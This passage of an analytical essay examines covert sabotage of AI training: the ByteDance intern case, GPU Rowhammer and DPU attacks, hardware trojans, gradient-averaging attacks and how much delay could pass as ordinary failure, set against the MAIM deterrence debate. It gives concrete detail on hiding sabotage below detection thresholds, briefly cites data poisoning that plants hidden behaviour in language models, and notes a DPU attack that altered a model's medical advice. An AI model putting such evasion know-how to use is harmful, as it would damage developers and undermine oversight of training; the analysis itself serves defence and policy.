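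The versions also describe different kinds of fault. Shutting down a program is a fail-stop fault, which its owner would notice as soon as they looked. The letter also describes stopped jobs, along with changes that made training go wrong without stopping it and tampering with colleagues' already trained models. Only these last two resemble silent corruption, so if Tian's version is complete, the case shows very little about whether a saboteur can secretly spoil a model.

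### What the team thought was wrong

Wu, citing a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, writes that training became unstable, results fell short of expectations, and another machine-learning team at the company could not find the cause. According to the letter, colleagues held meetings to debug the cluster and began to doubt their own scientific findings. Neither account includes what the team first suspected, but both suggest people were looking for a technical fault or a flaw in their research.

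It would have been reasonable for the engineers to assume the failures were accidental, given how common Wan and colleagues found ordinary failures to be on ByteDance's clusters. The engineers usually suspected software first, which is where the sabotage was, but they would have been looking for a mistake rather than something a colleague had done on purpose.

Research projects are also easier to sabotage unnoticed than production runs. When a team tries a new way of generating video, it doesn't know how well the method should work, so a poor result looks like evidence against the idea. The engineers whose simulations fast16 falsified may have faced the same difficulty. A company training the next version of an established model has more reason to suspect a poor result, because it can compare the loss with earlier runs and with smaller versions of the same model.

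According to the letter, Tian attended the debugging meetings and kept changing the sabotage in response to his colleagues' ideas. If so, the engineers' failure to find the cause is weaker evidence that they were incompetent, because Tian would have known about each new test. The makers of Stuxnet, by contrast, could only guess how the staff at Natanz would react.

All this fits the hiding hypothesis, but the evidence is a second-hand press report and an anonymous accusation. By ByteDance's dates, at most about three months passed between the first tampering and the dismissal, and they don't show how much of that time the team spent pursuing a false explanation.

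### What gave him away

It is not publicly known how ByteDance traced the interference to Tian. The letter mentions "clear evidence" found by the company but doesn't describe it. ByteDance may have used access records, since users of a shared cluster normally log in under their own accounts, but it may also have relied on a tip from a colleague or a pattern among the affected projects. The case therefore doesn't show that logs catch saboteurs.

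A criminal case at another Beijing company is better documented. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer who deleted another department's files in September 2024. His department had moved to a different cluster and told its staff three times that they would lose access to the old one, but his old account still worked and had full administrator rights. He started the deletion and went home. When the system's maintainers noticed 17 hours later, 89 terabytes of data were gone, including training material and the company's own models. The company's AI training stopped completely.

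The engineer said he had thought nobody needed the files. Prosecutors rejected this after finding his messages to an acquaintance, whom he had promised free use of the company's computers. They concluded he had deleted the files to make room for the acquaintance's model. More than a month after the deletion, he wrote that he would dare to do it again. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

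In that case nobody could have mistaken the damage for a worn-out chip, yet the company still took most of a day to notice it. A known account was logged in when the files disappeared, but it took the engineer's private messages to establish whether he had been careless or dishonest. An operator that found a tampered GPU would have more trouble establishing intent, because a chip contains no such messages and the person responsible may work for a different company in another country.

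### What altered hardware would change

An insider who sabotages software can choose the victim. Tian says he stopped one particular intern's program, and the letter accuses him of targeting projects that competed with his own. An altered chip would run whichever job the scheduler assigned to it. The saboteur also could not adjust it in response to what engineers said in a meeting, unless he or she could still reach the software that controls it.

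Once ByteDance identified the intern, it could close his account and reinstall the affected software, although it would also have had to check every saved model he could have changed. A tampered chip, by contrast, keeps computing wrongly until someone replaces it, even after the employee responsible is dismissed.

Engineers also test for the two differently. With deterministic replay, they can repeat a suspicious training step twice, changing one thing each time.

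| Repeat the step with | If the result changes, suspect |
|---|---|
| The same software on a different machine | The first machine's hardware |
| A trusted copy of the software on the same machine | The installed software |

If neither repeat changes the result, the cause is probably in the model, the data, or something both repeats share. Replicas that had all loaded the same altered software would have produced matching results, which would at least have made an isolated faulty chip an unlikely cause. It is unclear whether a ByteDance research team could replay its training steps exactly in 2024.

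According to the letter, some of the changes were also to shared software that the team's record of code changes did not cover. Engineers who reviewed only their own code would have missed them. The defence is to record each job's entire software environment and compare it with an approved version, which would catch innocent mistakes just as well.

Restricting access would help too. An industry insider told Lv that ByteDance had failed to separate its users' permissions properly, and recommended monitoring for unusual activity. The insider admitted that monitoring is expensive and requires coordination between departments. Research teams share machines and code because it makes them faster, so a company that restricts all access will slow its research. For a frontier run the delay seems worth accepting, since far fewer people need to be able to change the software than to see the results.

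None of these measures would stop an altered chip from entering the building, but they might make a hardware attack harder. A saboteur who wants a fault to pass an operator's tests has to know what those tests are, and an insider who sits in on debugging meetings could pass on that information without touching a machine.

### How much the case can support

The dismissal, the lawsuit and Tian's admission that he shut down another intern's program are well supported, and two outlets summarize the ruling the same way. Together they show that a person with ordinary access can disrupt training at a large AI company. Tian was a student, though he had interned at ByteDance for three years, and by every account the dispute was over computing power. A state that recruited or planted an employee could presumably do at least as much.

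The case is weak evidence about how much harm such a person could do. ByteDance says the interference was confined to research, and there is no sign that it made any released model worse. The case also doesn't show how long a more careful saboteur would avoid being caught. Tian was working against people he knew, over a grievance they may have known about, and ByteDance dismissed him within months.

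The lack of similar known cases does not show that such sabotage is rare. ByteDance confirmed nothing until about two months after it dismissed Tian, and then only because of a rumour. Other companies may have handled such cases privately, and sabotage mistaken for bad luck would never have been recorded as a case.

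## Deliberate faults in AI hardware: what researchers have shown

The ByteDance intern interfered with software, but security researchers have deliberately caused faults in AI hardware. Most of their demonstrations change the behaviour of a finished model while people are using it. No public demonstration appears to have covertly degraded a large training run through its hardware.

### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

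Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells laid out in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row dozens of times a second. A program that reads one row often enough between refreshes can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits it has no permission to change. Engineers had known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced it on an Nvidia graphics card.

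"GPUHammer: Rowhammer Attacks on GPU Memories are Practical" reports eight bit flips across the four memory banks tested on an A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The paper then tests four of these flips on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips could hit the top exponent bit of a weight, which multiplies the weight by 65,536 and turns 0.01 into about 655. One such flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. The other two flips hit the fraction bits and had almost no effect.

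The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which is possible where cloud customers take turns on one card. ECC also had to be off, because it repairs single bit flips and so defeats this attack. On the A6000, however, ECC takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows AI programs by 3–10%. Nvidia responded by urging customers to switch it on (The Hacker News, 2025).

### Attacks that get past ECC

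Two papers from the same University of Toronto group went further in 2026. In one of them, *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips to alter the tables that control which parts of a GPU's memory each program can reach. This let them change a single branch in Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library, a point where the program chooses between two paths. Models' accuracy fell from as high as 80% to zero, although their weights were intact and would have passed an inspection. The researchers also took control of the GPU's host computer. Like GPUHammer, this attack assumed that ECC was off.

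*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then flipped enough bits to overwhelm ECC. The table uses the paper's comparison of five attacks on the A6000 and counts flips with ECC off. Two of the attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, come from other papers.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious effect | Works with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruins a model's accuracy | No |
| GeForge | 18 | Takes over the host computer | No |
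| GPUBreach | 45 | Takes over the host computer | No |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Takes over the host computer | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Takes over the host computer | Yes |

ECC on the A6000 protects memory in blocks of 16 bytes. If three bits flip within a block, ECC can treat them as a single flip and change the wrong bit without reporting an error. With ECC on, GPUThor caused one silent error and 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair. The detected errors occurred about once an hour, and each stopped every program on the GPU. An attacker who wanted silent corruption would cause many crashes for each silent error, unless they first mapped the memory's weak spots, which took about four days on one GPU.

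The crashes could pass for worn-out memory. After nine of these errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the A6000 marked itself as eligible for return to the manufacturer. Lin and colleagues worry that customers could use this to get free replacements, but a victim of sabotage might also send away the evidence. However, the attack raises the count of corrected errors, which an operator can monitor. ByteDance's defective GPUs showed no such increase. The count is an imperfect alarm because it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

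None of this has worked on the chips that train frontier models. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor flipped any bits on the HBM cards the researchers tried. HBM may still be vulnerable, because Lin and colleagues, in the GPUBreach paper, read Nvidia's security notice as suggesting that several generations of its GPUs may be affected, including the H100's.

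Access is a further obstacle. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared scientific computing, noted in its alert about GPUThor that the attacker must be able to run custom programs on the GPU. A frontier run does not share its GPUs with strangers, so the attacker would have to be an insider or have already broken in. Rowhammer would be more useful to someone with a limited account who wanted full control of a machine than to someone who can already edit the training code.

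### The processors that look after a server

A data processing unit (DPU) is a small computer inside a data-centre server. It handles tasks such as networking and encryption. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker with access to a DPU could change an AI model's answers.

According to a CNN report published by Scripps News, Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights and greatly raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it. It required no hardware malfunction, because the DPU can normally read and write the server's memory.

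The attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches the DPU or BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. Nvidia, whose platform Eclypsium used, called the scenarios hypothetical and said they contained nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium replied that these protections depend on how customers configure them. Two independent specialists who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible, and one compared it to any other attack through direct memory access, which lets a device reach memory without going through the main processor. Nvidia therefore seems right that the method is familiar, but it can still work on a badly configured server.

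Attackers could realistically break into these processors. Nvidia's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of a common type of BMC and built nine working exploits. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, presented at a security conference, Eclypsium's Stas Lyakhov bypassed the start-up checks on an Nvidia DPU and used the DPU to attack the host server's memory.

For a training cluster, this route looks more serious than Rowhammer. It does not depend on the type of GPU memory, the attacker does not need to run anything on the GPUs, and the same firmware may run on thousands of servers. Reinstalling a server's operating system would not fix a compromised DPU, so an operator cleaning up after an intrusion would also have to check its firmware. Putting the management processors on a separate network would make them harder to reach.

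### Malicious circuits

A saboteur could also build the fault into the chip during design or manufacturing. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes how University of Florida researchers hid a circuit in the design of a small encryption component. After receiving three particular bytes, the circuit leaked the secret key through a status light. An AI assistant running standard design checks found a few memory elements the component did not need, and a simulation exposed the leak. Because the same team had planted the circuit, the test provides little evidence of how well the assistant would find an unknown one.

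The odds of the three bytes appearing by chance were about six in 100 million per clock cycle, so a short simulation could miss them. But a real chip running at a billion cycles a second would hit the trigger about 60 times a second if its data were random.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) added a circuit to the design of a commercial AI accelerator from Xilinx that customers load onto a reprogrammable chip. The circuit detected a particular traffic-sign model and replaced 30 of its weights as the accelerator processed them, so that the model misread signs carrying a certain mark. The stored model and its software remained clean, and the accelerator's circuitry grew by only 0.24%.

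The researchers did not have to tamper with manufacturing because the chip was reprogrammable. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) did have a chip made for *A2*. It was a simple general-purpose processor with a tiny malicious circuit that gave an ordinary program full control. No public work seems to have put a malicious circuit into a manufactured GPU or any other chip used for large training runs.

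The traffic-sign attack also required knowing the finished model in advance. A chip designer cannot know the weights of a model that will begin training years later, and those weights change at every training step.

### Why training is a harder target

A finished model is vulnerable because its weights stay fixed, so one changed weight affects every answer until someone reloads the model. During training, the software usually keeps a precise master copy of each weight and makes a fresh low-precision copy for each step, so a change to the low-precision copy lasts for only one step. A change to the master copy lasts longer, but later steps tend to correct it, as they do with accidental errors. If the change is as large as GPUHammer's, the loss will probably jump, and the operator can restore an earlier checkpoint.

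Tampering with code, as GPUBreach did, would work better against training, because every step uses the same library. But GPUBreach changed only the copy in the GPU's memory, and restarting a job loads a new one. The Llama 3 run stopped every 2.8 hours on average, counting planned stops, so ordinary interruptions would have kept removing the tampered code. The attacker would have to repeat the attack after each restart or alter the library on disk, where comparing it with an approved copy would reveal the change.

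An attacker may also have easier options than tampering with hardware. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoned training data the main threat to a model's integrity. They cite research from Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion weights. Anyone can put documents on the public internet without physical access to a frontier cluster, which few people have.

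Banerjee and Aarne also think that sabotage meant to make a model less capable is relatively easy to detect through performance monitoring and benchmarks. This view is convincing for severe damage, but less so for a new model that is only slightly worse than it should have been.

### One worker can move the average anywhere

Theorists have studied a more powerful saboteur than any in these experiments. In their models, several machines, called workers, each compute a gradient and send it to a central server, which averages the gradients. Some workers are faulty and may send any numbers. In a large training run, a worker corresponds to a data-parallel replica.

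Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* that plain averaging cannot withstand even one such worker. Suppose there are N workers, and the last one wants the average to equal some value U of its choice. It sends

g_N = N × U − (g_1 + … + g_(N−1)).

The average is then

(g_1 + … + g_(N−1) + g_N) / N = (N × U) / N = U.

A worker that knows the honest workers' gradients can set the average to any value it chooses, because its own gradient can cancel theirs out. If three honest workers send 1, 2 and 3, a fourth can send −46 and make the average −10. A worker that does not know the other gradients cannot set the average exactly, but it can send a number so large that the others hardly matter. Gradient clipping does not solve the problem, because it shortens the averaged gradient without changing its direction.

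Numbers that large are easy to spot, and Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum to exclude them. For each worker's gradient, Krum adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours among the other gradients. It then uses only the gradient with the smallest total. With 128 workers, it can tolerate up to 62 faulty ones under the paper's assumptions. Other researchers proposed taking the median of the workers' values for each weight, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

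### Small errors that agree

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small errors can get past these rules. Even fault-free workers return different results because each processes different data. Errors within this normal variation can go undetected, yet they can change the combined result if several faulty workers err in the same direction.

Suppose 26 of 128 workers are faulty, and let σ be the typical spread of the honest values for one weight. Each faulty worker shifts its value by σ. Nearly a third of honest values are at least that far from the average, so none of the 26 looks unusual. Together they move the plain average by

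(26 / 128) × σ = 0.20σ.

The random error in an average of 128 values is only σ/√128, or about 0.09σ, which is less than half the shift. Over 100 steps the shifts add up to 20σ, while the random errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.9σ. Training would correct some of the accumulated shift, but the faulty workers would keep adding to it.

The 2019 paper "A Little Is Enough" reported that corrupting 20% of the workers in a distributed training run was enough to cut the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%. The same method also planted hidden behaviours in image models without reducing their normal accuracy. The models were small, and the corrupted workers ran the attackers' own code.

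### What robust averaging costs

The robust rules also slow down a healthy run. The table shows the estimated slowdown for 128 replicas, assuming that the differences between them follow a normal distribution.

| Rule | What it discards | Extra data needed to match plain averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, cutting 20% at each end | The extreme values for each weight | About 14% |
| Median | Most of the information in all but the middle values | About 57% |
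| Krum | 127 of the 128 gradients | Up to 128 times as much data |

If this noise limited the pace of a 54-day run, the trimmed mean would add about eight days and the median about 31 days. ByteDance's continuous checks slowed training by less than 1%.

Real gradients also don't follow a normal distribution, and the median and trimmed mean can discard useful signal as a result. If a rare word appears in the data of only ten replicas out of 128, the weights that represent it have a gradient of zero on the other 118. Plain averaging keeps about a tenth of the signal from those ten replicas, but the median is zero. If the ten gradients point the same way, the trimmed mean also discards them all, and the model never learns the word.

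*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that existing robust rules could fail even with no faulty workers, and that attackers could defeat them by spreading small errors over many steps. Its solution to both problems includes having each worker send a running average of its own gradients. If that average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, the random noise in it shrinks to about 23% of its original size, while a constant error stays the same size. An error that was as large as the noise is then more than four times as large as the noise that remains, so a filter can find it.

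This takes extra memory, because each replica must store its own running average for every weight. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, these averages take up 1.6 terabytes per replica when stored as 32-bit numbers, or about 13 gigabytes on each of the replica's 128 chips. Replicas normally share one set of averages and can split its storage among them.

### How a real cluster differs

The theory assumes a saboteur has more freedom than tampered hardware would give. It allows a faulty worker to calculate a harmful gradient and coordinate it with others, which an altered multiplier cannot do. An attacker who controls a server's software or its DPU comes closer to this assumption.

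Each chip handles only part of its replica, so a saboteur who wanted to bias the same weights in 26 of Llama 3's 128 replicas would need an altered chip in the same position in each of the 26. A saboteur who couldn't control where chips were placed would have to alter about 3,300 of the 16,384 chips. An operator who expects at most a couple of dozen defective chips would notice if even a small fraction of the 3,300 failed a test.

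The theory usually assumes that nobody can check a worker's gradient, for example because its data is private. A company training on its own cluster can give two replicas the same data and require identical answers, as ByteDance does. Honest replicas then match exactly, so even a small error in one replica shows up as a mismatch.

In other respects a real cluster is less secure than the theory assumes. The robust rules need a trusted server to combine the gradients. In large runs the GPUs usually combine them among themselves, so a tampered GPU could corrupt the result after any filter had run. The rules also need a majority of honest workers, a weakness they share with comparisons between replicas. If most of the machines had been altered in the same way, a rule that rejects outliers would reject the healthy ones.

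## How much delay could pass for ordinary failure, and what it would be worth

A saboteur who crashes a training run stays hidden only while the number of crashes looks normal. Meta's figures for Llama 3 allow a rough estimate of how many extra crashes could go unnoticed and how long they would delay the run.

### Extra crashes

If the run's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days are the normal number, and failures are independent and come at a steady average rate, the count varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 20, the square root of 419. Only about one run in 40 without sabotage would exceed the average by more than two standard deviations, or 41 interruptions. At 15 minutes each, 41 extra interruptions would take about 10 hours, or 0.8% of the run.

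A saboteur who can cause only one kind of failure can cause less delay without being noticed, because operators sort failures by cause. Faulty network switches and cables stopped the Llama 3 run 35 times. By the same rule, about 12 more stops would stand out in that category, and 12 stops would delay the run by only three hours.

However, operators rarely know the normal rate this well, and failures are not always independent. Suppose each faulty part stops the job four times before someone replaces it. The 419 stops would then come from about 105 faults, and the standard deviation would be 4 × √105, or about 41 stops. The saboteur could add 82 stops instead of 41.

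The normal failure rate can also change. In the worst month on Meta's larger research cluster, the rate was about 2.7 times its average. On a new cluster, nobody has a reliable average, and the operator may accept twice as many failures as it planned for. The table shows how much delay different margins would allow on a run like Llama 3's, again assuming 15 minutes per stop.

| What the operator accepts as normal | Extra stops | Time lost | Share of the run |
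|---|---|---|---|
| Chance variation, independent failures | 41 | 10 hours | 0.8% |
| Chance variation, each fault causing four stops | 82 | 20 hours | 1.6% |
| Half as many failures again | 210 | 2.2 days | 4% |
| Twice as many failures | 419 | 4.4 days | 8% |
| The research cluster's worst month, throughout the run | 710 | 7.4 days | 14% |
| 3.5 times as many failures | 1,040 | 10.8 days | 20% |

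A 20% delay would therefore take additional failures equal to about 2.5 times the normal number, and the job would stop every 53 minutes. Engineers would certainly look for a cause at that rate, and probably at much lower rates, since Meta traced the high rates on its research clusters to a driver bug and a handful of servers with bad links. They might never conclude that the failures were deliberate, but fixing the faulty part would end the delay anyway. A delay of 1–4% seems a reasonable guess at what could pass unnoticed on a cluster that has run for a while, and perhaps 8% on a new one.

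Repeating the sabotage makes it easier to detect. Over four similar runs, 41 extra stops per run add up to 164, while two standard deviations of the total come to only 82. This assumes the operator has a record of failures without sabotage to compare with. If the tampering began when the cluster opened, the raised failure rate would look normal, though engineers trying to reduce failures in general might still remove its cause.

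### Failures that cost hours

The cost of each failure matters as much as the number. If a run normally has n failures that cost c hours each, chance variation can hide a delay of about

2 × √n × c.

At 15 minutes each, Llama 3's 419 stops add up to about 105 hours. Another run might lose the same 105 hours to 13 failures of about eight hours each. Seven extra failures could then pass for chance, adding about 56 hours of delay, or 4.3% of a 54-day run. That is more than five times the delay that could pass for chance among short crashes. Sabotage is harder to detect statistically when failures are rare and long, but engineers also investigate each one much more closely.

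Hendrycks and colleagues also mention disrupting the software that handles faulty GPUs, which would make every ordinary failure waste more time. If recovery took 30 minutes instead of 15, the Llama 3 run would have lost another 105 hours, or 8%, with no extra crashes. The attacker would need access to the operator's software. An operator that timed each restart would have hundreds of measurements to compare with earlier ones, so anyone who checked would easily notice a doubling.

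### Slower chips

A 5% slowdown would add 2.7 days to a 54-day run, and a 10% slowdown would add 5.4 days. Slowdowns of this size were common in the ByteDance jobs that Lin and colleagues examined, but mostly because of problems such as unevenly divided work. An operator who fixes those problems makes it harder to pass off tampering as an ordinary slowdown.

Delays from slow machines also don't add up the way delays from crashes do. Every step takes as long as its slowest replica, so if one replica is already 10% slow, a tampered chip that makes another 5% slow causes no further delay. A tampered machine delays the run only if it is in the slowest replica, which is where engineers looking for a speed-up will start. A saboteur could avoid standing out by slowing the whole fleet equally, for instance through the cooling system. But developers of frontier models usually test their software at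 smaller scale first, so they have some idea how fast the job should run. This probably limits a lasting hidden slowdown to a few percent, though that figure is a judgement, as nobody has published a test of it.

### Silent errors

The delay from silent errors depends almost entirely on how quickly the operator finds them. Meta counted six cases during the Llama 3 run, so about five more could pass for chance variation. With ByteDance's replay system, which usually removes the faulty machines within an hour of the alarm, five extra cases would delay the run by about five hours, or 0.4%. If the operator instead had to repeat 20 hours of training for each case, Zheng and colleagues' optimistic estimate, the delay would be about four days, or 8%.

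Diagnosing a fault could cause more delay than the training lost to it. One hardware fault at ByteDance took 14 days to diagnose by hand. If the whole cluster had stood idle throughout, that fault would have delayed a 54-day run by about a quarter of its length. An operator would normally restart from an earlier checkpoint and keep training while engineers searched for the fault, so the delay would usually be much shorter, though the engineers would still spend the same time searching. The delay to one run could therefore plausibly range from a few hours to a week or two, with the upper end applying to operators with poor detection.

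The delay from lost trust in results is harder to estimate in days. A research team that suspects its cluster may repeat experiments that were correct the first time. A team that doesn't suspect it may abandon a working method after a faulty test, and nobody would record this as a delay. Silent errors might do the most hidden harm this way, but the best evidence, the unsigned letter about the ByteDance intern, is weak.

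### What a few days are worth

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks, for safety reasons. This voluntary pause was longer than any delay in the table above. To delay one run by two weeks, a saboteur would need more than 1,300 crashes, each causing a 15-minute delay.

The gap between rival countries is even longer. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. Most assessments cited in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggest that China either already has models with advanced hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

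A one-off delay of two days makes little difference to a six-month gap. The table shows how long a saboteur would have to keep slowing the leader down for the delays to add up to six months. It assumes that sabotage slows all of the leader's work by the same percentage, which overstates the effect because writing software, preparing data and testing models would mostly continue as before.

| Constant slowdown | Time lost per year | Time needed to lose six months |
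|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 3 days | 62 years |
| 4% | 15 days | 12.5 years |
| 8% | 29 days | 6 years |
| 20% | 73 days | 2.5 years |

A state would also have to slow several companies at once. If it delayed one American developer by four days, the others would carry on, and the United States as a whole might lose no time.

Each day of delay could matter more if AI systems took over AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. At a decade per month, research would move 120 times faster, and a 10-hour interruption would lose as much progress as a 50-day interruption does now. But crashing one training run would not stop AI systems already doing research on other chips, and the developer could set some of them to look for the fault. The value of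 a delay therefore depends on its timing, but this example does not show that a saboteur could cause one at the right moment.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage could not only gain time but also deter states from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. They argue that no major power would let a rival build it, because whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. A state that tried should therefore expect others to disable its project first. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

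They set out the possible attacks as an escalation ladder. The last column below is an inference from the cases in earlier sections and isn't part of their proposal.

| Rung | Examples they give | Would the target notice an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, making GPUs fail more often, stealing weights | Only if it investigates |
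| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | Yes |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or power plants | Yes |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

The paper gives two reasons to expect covert sabotage to work. First, hackers could quietly degrade training so the finished model performs poorly. No public experiment has shown this on a large model through faulty hardware. Second, training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives attackers cover. Many runs were unpredictable in this way, but training doesn't have to be. ByteDance made its production training repeatable bit for bit with almost no loss of speed, which removes much of that cover.

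### Delay without denial

The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of dangerous AI, objects that sabotage of this kind is too weak to deter anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes deterrence by denial, where a state threatens to make an action fail, from deterrence by punishment, where it threatens to make the other side regret the action even if it succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is meant as denial. But developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference before the end and could return to an earlier checkpoint. They would lose some progress, but the project would continue.

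MIRI expects attacks that destroy hardware to have the same limit. A country's AI chips differ in design and belong to several organisations, so defenders could identify an attack and switch machines off before it reached most of them. As a precedent, MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, though how much delay it caused is disputed.

The post also draws on tabletop exercises simulating an AI race between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep progressing, though somewhat more slowly. The author had not yet seen an exercise in which sabotage, or even physical strikes, stopped AI development altogether. The author acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players' assumptions about sabotage partly determine the outcomes. But the result agrees with the estimates above, in which hidden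 interference slows a run by a few percent.

A state that believes superintelligence would bring permanent security, or that losing the race would mean subjugation, would hardly give up its project to avoid a delay of a few percent. MIRI concludes that the threat would have to include wider punishment, which is more dangerous. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by stopping an AI project voluntarily as by having a rival destroy it, so even a credible threat gives it little reason to stop. Hidden sabotage gives it even less reason, because a developer that carries on loses a few days instead of the whole project.

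Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable, its source is clear and retaliation almost certainly succeeds. AI development advances gradually, with no single event like a missile launch, so a rival would struggle to say which step crossed the line, and some projects might be hard to see at all. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, also objects that visibility is poor. Wildeford and Delaney add that the target can deter the saboteur too. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so a Chinese leader considering a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to take the risk of nuclear retaliation into account.

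This last objection applies mainly to overt attacks. An extra 41 crashes would not provoke a nuclear response, and the victim would have to recognise them as an attack before it could respond at all.

### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation and so requires the victim to know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival succeeds, and the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody learns who was responsible. They also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping superintelligence. Escalating attacks would communicate growing alarm and force the rival to divert money and effort from research to protection. If the rival protected itself heavily and refused to negotiate, other states would know that its intentions were hostile.

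The argument about protection is weak for hardware faults. ByteDance's continuous checks slow its training by less than 1%, and the company installed them because ordinary defects were causing delays. An operator that checks its arithmetic and keeps spare GPUs therefore gives up little and reveals nothing about its intentions. The argument is stronger for physical protection, such as underground data centres, and perhaps for strict limits on staff access, which slow research.

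Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line that would justify sabotage, the use of a large fleet of AI systems to do AI research without human involvement. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The United States, for example, has never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for precision about what would trigger sabotage, but it doesn't address whether the target could recognise sabotage once it began.

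### A hidden attack cannot warn anyone

Hidden sabotage therefore cannot deter a developer. If the developer thinks its GPUs are wearing out, it will replace them and continue. The damage can influence its decisions about superintelligence only if it realises that someone is causing the damage in response to those decisions.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the developer need not know who sabotaged a training run, but it does need to know that someone did. Their claim that early escalations act as a message depends on this, and so does the original paper's condition that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. The methods most likely to pass as routine failure are therefore the least suited to sending that message.

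A state might try to avoid the problem by making its general ability to sabotage runs known while hiding each attack. Developers would then fear sabotage without being able to identify it, but they would also start to suspect it in ordinary failures, and a government could retaliate over a driver bug. Suppose a rival sabotages one run in 20, and half of those runs show an unusually high number of failures. Suppose bugs and bad parts cause an equally high number in a quarter of the untouched runs. Out of 1,000 runs, 25 sabotaged runs and about 238 untouched ones would have high counts, so only about one alarming run in ten would be a real attack. These numbers are invented, but ordinary causes of high failure rates are common enough that some imbalance of this kind is likely.

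Alternatively, the saboteur could stay hidden during the attack and reveal it privately afterwards. To be believed, it would have to supply details that only the attacker could know, such as which machines it had altered. The victim could then remove those machines, inspect everything from the same source and close the route the attacker had used. The saboteur would lose that access, and might need years to regain access to a chip supplier. A state with several independent routes could give one up and still threaten further attacks, but that threat would depend on the routes it had not revealed.

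MIRI mentions a different use for the lower rungs of the ladder. A state unsure whether mild measures will suffice may try them before it considers anything more dangerous. Covert sabotage suits this purpose because it can fail without starting a crisis. But a state using it this way is trying to hold the project back directly, so the victim does not need to understand why the project is delayed.

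### The case for hidden delay

A state that only wants time avoids the tension. It might want to finish its own model first, prepare its defences or negotiate an agreement. It does better if the victim never discovers the sabotage, because a victim who blames bad luck will not retaliate or look for how the attacker got in.

Discussion of sabotage has spread beyond its original proponents. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers what the United States could do if China were about to develop human-level AI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the report, includes cyberattacks among the options and writes that they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He treats missile strikes as the last and most dangerous option.

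The Chinese response suggests why a government might prefer secrecy. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in a state-run newspaper, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and asks how close the report's ideas are to official policy. The editorial mainly objects to military strikes, and it does not predict how Beijing would respond to covert interference. Still, even a think tank's public discussion of attacking AI projects did diplomatic harm.

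Hidden delay would help most when two projects were days or weeks apart, or when a government needed a little time to finish something already under way. It would do much less for a state six months behind. If both sides sabotaged each other equally, as in MIRI's exercises, neither would gain on the other, but both would reach superintelligence later. A state that feared losing control of the technology might count the delay as a success.

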